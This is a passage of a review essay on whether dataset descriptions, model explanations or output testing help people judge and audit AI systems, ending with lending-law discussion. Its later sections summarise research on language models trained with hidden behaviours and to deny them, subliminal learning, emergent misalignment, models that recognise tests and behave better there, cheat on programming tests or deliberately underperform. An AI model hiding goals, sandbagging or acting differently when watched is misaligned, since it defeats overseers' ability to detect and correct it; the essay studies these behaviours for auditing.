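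The experiment did not include a fuller disclosure, which might have changed the result. One sentence saying that the model used only race and gender would have revealed the rule. The model's predictions for the similar candidates might also have revealed it, if several of them were Black men. Anyone who knew that 94.8% of all candidates passed could have worked out that the model was less accurate than predicting that everyone would pass. Participants who could change a candidate's race and run the model again would have seen the prediction change.

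However, even a complete description of the training data could only have given people reasons to be suspicious, such as the exam results of Black men. It would not have revealed the rule, because the same records could have produced an ordinary model based on grades. The experiment is therefore good evidence that true but selected facts can increase over-reliance, and weaker evidence about honest dataset explanations. It also can't separate the effect of the charts from that of the similar candidates, because the last group received both.

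Showing people past cases can increase their trust in a good model without increasing it in a bad one. *Effects of Influence on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making* (2019) reports a study in which people could check training examples that had affected a prediction a lot or a little. Their trust in the predictions rose only when the examples were influential and the model performed well. This result is encouraging for training-data attribution, but a model that performs well still makes mistakes, and higher trust does not show that people could tell which predictions were wrong.

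### Explanations that leave out race

The facts in the bar-exam experiment had little to do with how the model worked. An explanation can also match a model's decisions almost perfectly while hiding what people would object to, as *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed with a model for bail decisions.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant should count. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model from readable if-then rules that used race and gender but not jail time or missed court dates. A computer then searched for other sets of rules that would lead to nearly the same decisions while mentioning only certain inputs.

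Of the students, 41 each read one of the four versions and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it:

| What the students read | Agreement with the model's decisions | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

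The explanations could mislead people because race and gender were correlated with other inputs, a problem that also affected ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even an explanation that always agrees with the model can mislead people in this way.

The experiment gives some support to Rudin's case for readable models, since nearly everyone who read the actual rules rejected them. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but it did not protect those who had not read the rules.

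Another six students could ask for different explanations, such as one showing how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group was small, so this is only weak evidence that users should be able to choose which question an explanation answers.

The students gave a yes or no answer about the model as a whole and did not judge individual defendants. Lakkaraju and Bastani also counted the model as untrustworthy because students who read its rules rejected it, not because its decisions turned out badly. The students might have found it much harder to recognise a model that used acceptable inputs in a harmful way.

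### Readable models and unusual cases

A model can have sensible rules and still be badly wrong about a particular case. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people notice such mistakes more often when they can see how the model works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that calculated a weighted sum.

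In the first experiment, a model predicted apartment prices from either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either shown to participants or hidden. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models predicted the same rounded price, so only the presentation varied. Participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and made their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high.

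People who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants. On the two odd apartments, people who could see the weights were *less* likely to correct the price. The same happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average.

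Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. Their third and fourth experiments support this. In the third, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, when people saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

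The third experiment also measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. The readable two-input model and the hidden eight-input model influenced people about equally. This measure alone cannot show whether people used the advice well, because it counts moves towards right and wrong prices the same way.

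These results cast doubt on the idea that a loan officer will catch more mistakes if she can see the points table next to each application. They matter less for the pneumonia model, which doctors had plenty of time to read before anyone used it. The participants in the price experiments were lay people, and they could catch mistakes about only two apartments, which shared the same peculiarity.

The helpful note described the specific case rather than the model. A lender could do something similar by marking applications that differ from most of its training data. If a self-employed applicant's file said "only 50 of our 20,000 past borrowers were self-employed", the loan officer would see this fact when she needed it. She might forget it if she read it in a general description of the data.

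### Arguments for and against an answer

Language models can write fluent explanations for both right and wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how these explanations affect people who cannot easily check the answers. They gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

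There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the full text the model had generated while working on the problem, and the third saw a summary of that text instead. The fourth saw a different language model's argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw that model's arguments for and against it.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust |
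|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50%.

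Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their introduction adds that explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was actually lower in all four groups with explanations. If explanations only persuaded people, they would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, and false trust would move closer to 50%. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so the gap between the two was as large as with two-sided arguments.

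The explanations probably contained some useful information, which would explain why the group with only the answers did badly. Palod and colleagues suggest instead that this group's members knew too little to judge the answers, but people were assigned to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little. People who read only an argument for the answer accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, more than any other group, and this is the best evidence of persuasion.

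All these differences may be partly due to chance. The significance tests compare each group only with the group that saw both sides, so they don't show whether any other explanation was better or worse than none. Two of the twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance were significant. People who saw both sides judged more answers correctly than those who saw only the answers (60.4% against 53.1%, p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw the one-sided argument (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve comparisons. In a simpler analysis in the same appendix, the intervals for both differences include zero.

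The researchers did not test the differences in false trust. The rate was 40.9% with two-sided arguments (95% interval 32.2% to 50.3%) and 47.3% with the answer alone (38.2% to 56.5%), so the underlying rates could easily be the same. Two-sided arguments are promising, but this experiment is too small to establish that they work.

In the clearest result, people said in 83.0% of cases that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning text. But a different model had written the one-sided argument, under instructions to defend the answer whether or not it was right, so it could not show how the AI had reached its answer. A company that chose explanations by how helpful users found them might choose the kind that led people to accept the most wrong answers.

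Palod and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether it was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues found the same for explanations from language models, but sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. This makes sense because a reader can check a source or notice that two statements conflict without having to solve the problem. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people who saw how confident a system was in each prediction adjusted their trust to match. Their decisions did not improve, because they still could not tell right predictions from wrong ones at the same level of confidence.

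### Using explanations to improve a model

People who can change a model may need different information from people who can only accept or reject its advice. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 nurses, paramedics and other healthcare workers to improve a model that predicted diabetes. It had learned from the records of 768 women, which had serious flaws, such as a suspicious number of zeros among the measurements. Participants had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy above 80%. They could exclude inputs or patients from the training data or choose automatic corrections, and the system then retrained the model.

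One group saw information about the training data, including the spread of each measurement, extreme values and a score for data quality. Another saw the model's most important inputs and main decision rules. A third saw both kinds of information, and 16 of its 18 members improved the model. This group also achieved significantly higher accuracy than either of the others.

The comparison between data and model explanations is less clear. The paper reports success rates of 59.25% for the data group and 40% for the model group, with group sizes of 25 and 27, respectively. But the percentages correspond to 16 of 27 and 10 of 25, so the paper must have swapped either the success rates or the group sizes. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The task also favoured information about the data, since participants could change only the data.

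Dropout may explain part of the advantage of seeing both kinds of information. The researchers randomly assigned 92 people to three groups and later excluded 22 who had not answered all the questions or finished the tasks. If the groups started out about equal, the one that saw both lost around 13 of its 31 members, while the other two lost about five each. Participants found the combined version more demanding, so those who finished it may have been more persistent than average. Removing patients from the data can also raise a model's accuracy without making it better for the patients a clinic sees.

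The three groups differed in how well they improved the model, but their trust and understanding were about the same, so a questionnaire about those would have missed the difference. Every group received explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much either kind helped compared with none.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also interviewed 30 other healthcare workers. Sixteen felt that information about the model alone was not enough or gave them nothing to act on. They already had views on which measurements mattered in diabetes, and a ranking of inputs did not help them decide what to change. Nineteen thought it important to be open about flaws in the data. These answers fit the main result, since knowing the flaws helps people see what to repair, and the ranking of inputs may help them see which repairs will make a difference.

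### An experiment that would compare all three routes

These studies used different tasks, people and measures, so comparing their results cannot establish whether a description of the data, an explanation of the model or a record of results is most useful. Anik and Bunt varied the description of the data but did not use a working system. Yin and colleagues varied an accuracy figure without explaining the model. A direct comparison would involve showing people the same decisions and changing only what they learn about the system.

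Suppose each participant judges 24 real loan applications with known outcomes, and the system is wrong about eight of them. Everyone sees the application and the recommendation, and one group sees nothing else. A second group also sees a dataset explanation, a third sees the model's rules, and a fourth sees its past error rates by type of borrower. A fifth group reads true but irrelevant facts of about the same length, to measure how much people are impressed just by having more to read.

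The experiment should also vary which applications the system gets wrong. In one version, it is wrong mainly about self-employed people, because the training data contains few of them. In another, it is wrong mainly about seasonal workers, because it treats a missed payment the same for everyone. In a control version, its mistakes are spread randomly across applications. No disclosure can help people find random mistakes, so any change in how often they accept the system's decisions would show a general shift in their willingness to follow it.

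The people who write the disclosures should not know where the system fails. Otherwise, they could point participants to the fault or, like Correll and colleagues, steer them away from it. They should also choose which types of borrower to report error rates for before they see any results, because already knowing which groups to look at would give a record of results an unfair advantage.

The main measure would be how much more often participants accept right recommendations than wrong ones. At the end, participants could say whether they would adopt the system and how much they trust it, and the researchers could check whether these answers match their decisions. Some participants should be loan officers, because an explanation of the model may help only people who know enough about lending to spot a bad rule.

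Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose people with no extra information accept half of the wrong recommendations, and a disclosure reduces this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 385 judgements of wrong recommendations in each group. Palod and colleagues had about 100. If each person made eight such judgements, 48 people per group would be enough if the judgements were independent, but one person's judgements tend to be similar, so about 80 would be safer. Testing five kinds of information with three versions of the system would take 15 groups, or about 1,200 people, slightly fewer than in the first apartment experiment.

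If error rates by type of borrower were the most help in telling good decisions from bad ones for both self-employed and seasonal workers, loan officers would have good reason to ask for results first, in line with Norvig's argument. The dataset explanation might instead help only with self-employed applicants, and the model's rules only with seasonal workers. A lender that does not yet know where its system fails would then have to provide both.

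## Which route finds a fault nobody has announced

A loan officer judges one recommendation at a time, but an auditor or regulator has to judge the whole system, and she most needs to find the faults nobody has told her about. Once somebody suspects a fault, a tester can usually check it with little work by changing one detail in a hundred applications and seeing whether the decisions change. But a tester won't think to change the hour at which people apply, for example, if she has never considered it.

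The husky experiment does not show whether explanations help at this earlier stage, because many of the students had thought of snow before they saw an explanation. Testing this requires models with faults that the researchers know about but the investigators do not. Most researchers therefore plant the faults themselves.

### A hospital tag on an X-ray

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photos of dogs, after adding a meaningless cue to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, they put a particular hospital's tag on the X-ray of every child who had not reached puberty. Other cues were stripes or a blurred background. They classed a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more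 than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

The researchers tried feature attribution, influence functions and concept scores, which measure how much a model relies on something the user names. When an image contained the tag, feature attribution usually highlighted it, but it often did so for sound models too, which could lead an investigator to reject one. Neither feature attribution nor concept scores reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers looked for it.

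An investigator who doesn't know about the tag has a harder task. She may look only at images without it, and she cannot ask for a concept score for something she has not thought of. To see how people would cope, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

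| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning about possible cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had a warning and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. The explanations were some help to the others, since those who saw feature attribution or concept scores were less keen on the faulty model than on the sound one. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would need a clearer signal.

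The explanations may contain more information than people can see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human investigator with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple images and used the classifier to predict from a single explanation whether the model was faulty. When the cue was a small square in the corner, the classifier was right 80% of the time with feature attribution and 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. With influential training images, it was right at least 86% of the time even when the image did not contain the square.

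The classifier, though, had learned from explanations of 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or sound. The experiment shows that the information exists, but an investigator with one model and an unknown fault might not be able to use it, because she has no such collection to learn from.

### Fifty-six language models with hidden behaviours

Language models can have many more kinds of fault, and some appear only in particular conversations. In *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues compared tools for finding such faults. They trained copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise. They taught each behaviour through either sample conversations or 40,000 documents that described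 it. They also used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to admit to the behaviour. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
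|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and generated user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and answers with a fixed beginning, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and activations shifted towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text instead of answering a question. The helper was another language model, which wrote many varied openings and collected the results. Without the helper, the three output-based techniques did no better than chat, partly because the investigator rarely used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it.

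None of the five tools that read or changed the model's internals did as well as the best output-based tools. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four points. Shifting a model's activations towards honesty hurt results the most, because the models often confessed to faults they did not have, which the investigator then wasted effort pursuing.

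Examining a model's internals did sometimes lead the investigator to the right suspicion. With one model whose answers were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 by using a sparse autoencoder, which picked out concepts related to government and regulation. Using text completion with a helper, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16.

The best output-based tools probably worked by recovering pieces of the training data. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents that described the hidden behaviour, and these models tend to continue plain text in the style of those documents. When the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers had to generate a user's message, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as in its training conversations. An investigator with the training data could presumably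 have found most of the 14 behaviours by reading a few pages, but AuditBench did not include that option.

For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points over chat. The investigator missed most of the hidden behaviours in these models with every method.

### Ten decisions and a hidden rule

A tool that reads a model's internals can look useful even when the model would have described its rule if asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate what such tools contribute from what asking would reveal. The experiment is also closer to a loan decision than AuditBench is, because each model answers yes or no based on ten fields.

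Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small language models, each with its own hidden rule. A model deciding whether to buy a car, for example, might use only the price and the year, and ignore the colour, brand and other fields. Each rule used one to four fields. A third of the models learned to give their real reasons, a third to give false reasons based on irrelevant fields, and a third to give no reasons.

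An automated investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. Another language model then applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the result matched the model's actual decision:

| Evidence | No reasons | Real reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
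| Plus the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching, a refinement of it | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Asking a model for its reasons worked best when the reasons it gave were the real ones. When the reasons were missing or false, the two gradient methods added about three to five points, and the other internal tools produced no reliable gain.

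The gradient methods were better at identifying the fields in the rule than at recovering the exact cut-offs. For models that gave no reasons, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. This could matter a great deal in lending, where a regulator who learns that a model uses a forbidden field doesn't need to know the cut-off.

Gradient attribution measures how quickly the model's preference for "yes" changes when its representation of a field changes slightly, so it is much like a one-change test done with calculus. The sparse autoencoder and the other tools mostly detected which fields were present, not whether the model used them.

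The experiment put output testing at a disadvantage because the ten decisions came from random cases. A tester who could choose the cases would take one and change each field in turn, which needs only eleven runs and would reveal many of the fields that matter. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that testers can choose cases this way in real audits.

### A limit on what internals can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can improve predictions of a model's decisions:

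0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | A new case |
| Y | The model's decision on that case, yes or no |
| D | The decisions the tester has already seen |
| V | The reasons the model gave |
| W | What the tool reads from the model's internals |
| A(…) | The best accuracy anyone could achieve in predicting Y from X and the evidence in the brackets |
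| I(Y; W \| D, V, X) | How much W reduces the remaining uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X |

The left side holds because a perfect tester could always ignore W, but real testers may not do so. AuditBench's investigator did worse with some tools than without them.

For the right side, let p be the chance that the decision is "yes", given the evidence so far. The best guess is whichever answer is more likely, and it is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. W can therefore improve accuracy only by changing p, and Pinsker's inequality limits how much a given amount of information can change p on average.

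Suppose that, after seeing some decisions, a tester gives each of two possible answers a 50% chance of being right for the next case, and the tool then raises one of them to 60%. Her uncertainty, measured with natural logarithms, falls from 0.693 to 0.673, so I is 0.020. The limit on her improvement in accuracy is √(½ × 0.020), or 10 percentage points, which matches her actual improvement from 50% to 60%. If the tool only repeats what the decisions had already shown, I and the improvement are both zero.

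Internals are therefore most valuable where outputs leave the most uncertainty. If the tester can run the new case through the model, she knows Y and no tool can add anything. Internals can help only with cases she cannot run or has not thought to run, and unsuspected faults occur in the second group. The limit does not guarantee that a tool will help there, since it may fail to extract information that the internals contain.

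The proof doesn't depend on where W comes from, so the same limit applies if W describes the training data. But Y is the model's decision, which may be wrong, so a tester who could predict every refusal would still need repayment records to find out which were mistakes.

### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran language models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the answers and flag anything unexpected. Claude then edited the prompts to find the cause, collecting 30 new answers for each edit.

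In one conversation, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a program containing the function call randomNum(10, 2), which returns a whole number from 2 to 11. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for instance giving it as 2 to 9. The program called the function's two inputs "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 answers. It had evidently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

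Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether information about a model's internals helped predict such results. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. In some versions of the test, it could also consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions for either model studied. The result was the same with a predictor from OpenAI or Google, and after a night of automated attempts to improve the prompts and settings.

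The tools' output usually mentioned both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, one of the tools that produce descriptions identified the detail as the cause only 0.6% of the time. An investigator could learn that the model was representing "max" and a range of numbers without learning that the name had caused the error.

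Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. It is also unclear how many of the results anyone could have predicted. In practice, an investigator who can run the model would just try the edit. A full investigation, usually with 10 to 15 edits, cost about $2 in fees for the investigating model.

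Advocates of inspecting model internals might reply that the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at testing them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models that predated the cases. Both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

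This weakens the argument that examining internals gives people ideas they would not otherwise have. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included. Somebody had also already noticed the behaviour in all four cases. A fault that has not yet appeared in any output people have read is harder to find.

### Training data that looks harmless

None of these three comparisons let the investigator read the training data. Two discoveries from 2025 suggest that reading it would not always help.

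The first is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student then often names the owl as its favourite animal, although someone reading every line of its training data would find only numbers.

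Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for add-ons of medium size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues replied that the earlier team had not adjusted the learning rate, the size of each training step, to the size of the add-on. With that adjustment, they found that the effect was strongest with the smallest add-on. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its parameters trained did so 3% of the time.

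Feng and colleagues also produced the effect in large add-ons by penalising big changes to the parameters, and in fully trained students by using far more data. They therefore think anything that pushes training towards simpler solutions can strengthen the effect. This is a problem for developers, who often use such penalties to keep a model from changing in unexpected ways.

In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher prefers something such as the United Kingdom and answers ordinary questions. Researchers remove every answer that mentions the preferred thing, and an AI judge that knows what to look for removes subtler hints, but the preference still passes to the student. Later investigators found traces in this data that people and AI judges could often identify by reading it. Another variant selects genuine examples from an existing dataset, rather than generating text, according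 to how well they fit a hidden preference, so only the selection is biased.

A dataset explanation could still warn readers about subliminal learning if it recorded where the data came from. Noting that another language model had generated the numbers, and what instructions it was given, would be more useful than showing the numbers themselves. This note would go under Anik and Bunt's collection heading.

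The second discovery is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on flawed code that the user had requested for teaching.

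Here a programmer who read the data would see that something was wrong with it, but she could not easily foresee how far the damage would spread. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a broad ideology arising from training on one narrow, deliberately chosen stance. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why this happens. Training may strengthen a "persona" that the model already contained, the data may imply bad intentions, or the cause may lie in the training process.

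The same data can also produce a model with or without the fault, depending on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping earlier could prevent it. In a related experiment with medical data, stopping early kept untruthful answers from spreading in 67% of cases. A description of the data would have been the same whether or not training was stopped early.

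Training-data attribution can sometimes connect the harm to its source afterwards. Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers from two models trained on the flawed code. They then compared how each training example would change a model with how the harmful answers would change it. In random pairs of one flawed and one secure example, the flawed one matched the harmful answers better 86.5% of the time for one model and 60.4% for the other, where guessing would score 50%. But they needed the harmful answers first, so the method does not reveal an unknown fault.

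The method is more useful for finding unexpected causes of a type of harm that people already worry about. Reddy and colleagues searched a dataset of 939,343 examples for those most similar in effect to unsafe answers, and removed the top fifth. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into unsafe answers, and the success rate of one standard attack fell by up to 22%. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, which few people would have thought to look for.

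### When a test changes the behaviour

Output testing relies on a system behaving in use as it did in the test. Experiments on subliminal learning show that this can easily fail. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that introduced the student as ChatGPT. With the same instruction, 97.9% of the student's answers to questions about favourite animals mentioned the wolf. With an instruction that introduced it as Qwen, only 0.9% did, so a tester who used that instruction would have missed the preference.

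*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on flawed code. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour greatly reduced the bad behaviour in standard tests, but some of it still appeared, though rarely, when the prompt resembled the original training data. Here the data and output routes can work together, because a tester who knew the model had been trained on code would know which prompts to try.

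Needham and colleagues, cited by Zhong and colleagues, reported in 2025 that language models can often recognise when people are evaluating them. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it does in use, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural methods are therefore not robust against a model that deceives its developers. They add that it is unclear whether today's methods for reading internals are good enough to make up for this weakness.

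This is the best argument for continuing to develop those methods. Anthropic has examined its models' internals to investigate whether they recognised tests without mentioning it in their answers. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the right answer in such cases, so it is hard to know how much to trust the tools. The tools' failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign, although it does not prove that they fail when the answer is unknown.

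A lender's weighted sum cannot distinguish test applications from real ones, but a language model that reads the whole form might, which is a good reason to test the language model with real files.

### From language models to loans and X-rays

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. It can also leave concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the conversation, which an investigator can look for. Karvonen and colleagues found no such anomalies in natural behaviour, where the cause is usually an ordinary detail of the prompt. Internal tools had modest success in AuditBench, and they would therefore likely do worse on natural faults.

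Tests with automated investigators, however, may understate how much the tools can help experts. In AuditBench, a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Human teams have done better in some exercises. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. They also cite an exercise in which testing outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

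For a typical credit model, the choice between testing outputs and reading internals matters less. If the model has ten inputs and a tester tries a low, medium and high value for each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which a computer can run in seconds. Because she can vary every input, she can test the time of application without first suspecting it. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma pattern by reading their model, but they would also have seen it if they had run every patient's record with and without asthma.

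No tester can try every possible X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues mention a real hip-fracture model that relied on which scanner had taken the image. Testing such a model at a hospital with different scanners would probably show that it was less accurate there, even if nobody had thought of scanners. The test would not show why, so the hospital might then need the training records or the model's internals to find the cause. The results on unknown cues therefore apply most directly to medical images, although Adebayo and colleagues tested only added tags, stripes and blur.

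To find out which route detects the most unannounced faults, researchers would need real credit and medical models with naturally occurring faults that were discovered only after years of use. They could mix these with models that have held up well and assign each audit to a team at random. One team would get only the training data, another only the internals, a third unlimited runs of the model, and a fourth its record of outcomes. The teams would have equal time and would not know which models had failed. A fault would count only if tests on new cases confirmed it, and false alarms would count against a team.

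A study would need about 76 independent audits for each route to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between chat and text completion in AuditBench. Companies would have to hand over models whose faults had embarrassed them, along with the training data. The strongest evidence for reading internals would be confirmed faults that the teams reading internals found and the teams with unlimited runs of the same models missed.

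## What the law makes companies show

An audit can show that a lender's model is reliable without telling a refused applicant why the lender turned her down. Whether the lender owes her an explanation is partly a legal question. Laws differ in what they make companies disclose, and some of the most useful information goes to regulators instead of the people affected.

### Three uses for an explanation

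*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) says that an explanation can help a person understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better result next time. One piece of information rarely does all three. If a lender tells a 55-year-old that his age counted against him, he understands the decision and may have grounds to contest it, but he can't change his age to get a better result.

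Explaining decisions also takes time. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, point out that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. They argue that society expects an explanation when the decision affects someone else, knowing about an error would be of some use, and there is reason to suspect an error.

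A refused loan clearly meets the first two conditions. The third is harder for the applicant to meet, because a model with a good record gives her little reason to suspect an error, and she may be unable to find a mistake in her file until she knows what the lender considered. Wachter and colleagues would require explanations for all automated decisions, including favourable ones. The cost argument is weaker for computers than for doctors, since a lender that has built the software can explain each further decision at almost no cost. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think such software is generally feasible but sometimes onerous to build.

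The law sometimes protects people without requiring an explanation. Under American product liability law, someone injured by a badly designed product can claim damages whatever the manufacturer's reasons were. This would be hard to copy in lending, because a refused applicant cannot prove that she would have repaid, whereas an injured customer can point to the injury.

### What would have had to be different

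Wachter and colleagues propose counterfactual explanations, which describe how a person's details would have had to differ for the system to reach another result, with everything else unchanged. Ideally, the difference is as small as possible. The recipient does not need to know anything about the model's internals.

Suppose the lender uses the points table and refuses anyone whose risk is above 40%. The table gives two points for debts above half a year's income, one for two or more missed payments and one for an income below $35,000. The applicant earns $30,000, owes $18,000 and has two missed payments on file. Any one of three changes would have got her the loan:

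| Change | Points | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 60% |
| Debts of $15,000 instead of $18,000 | 2 | 17% |
| Income of $35,000 instead of $30,000 | 3 | 35% |
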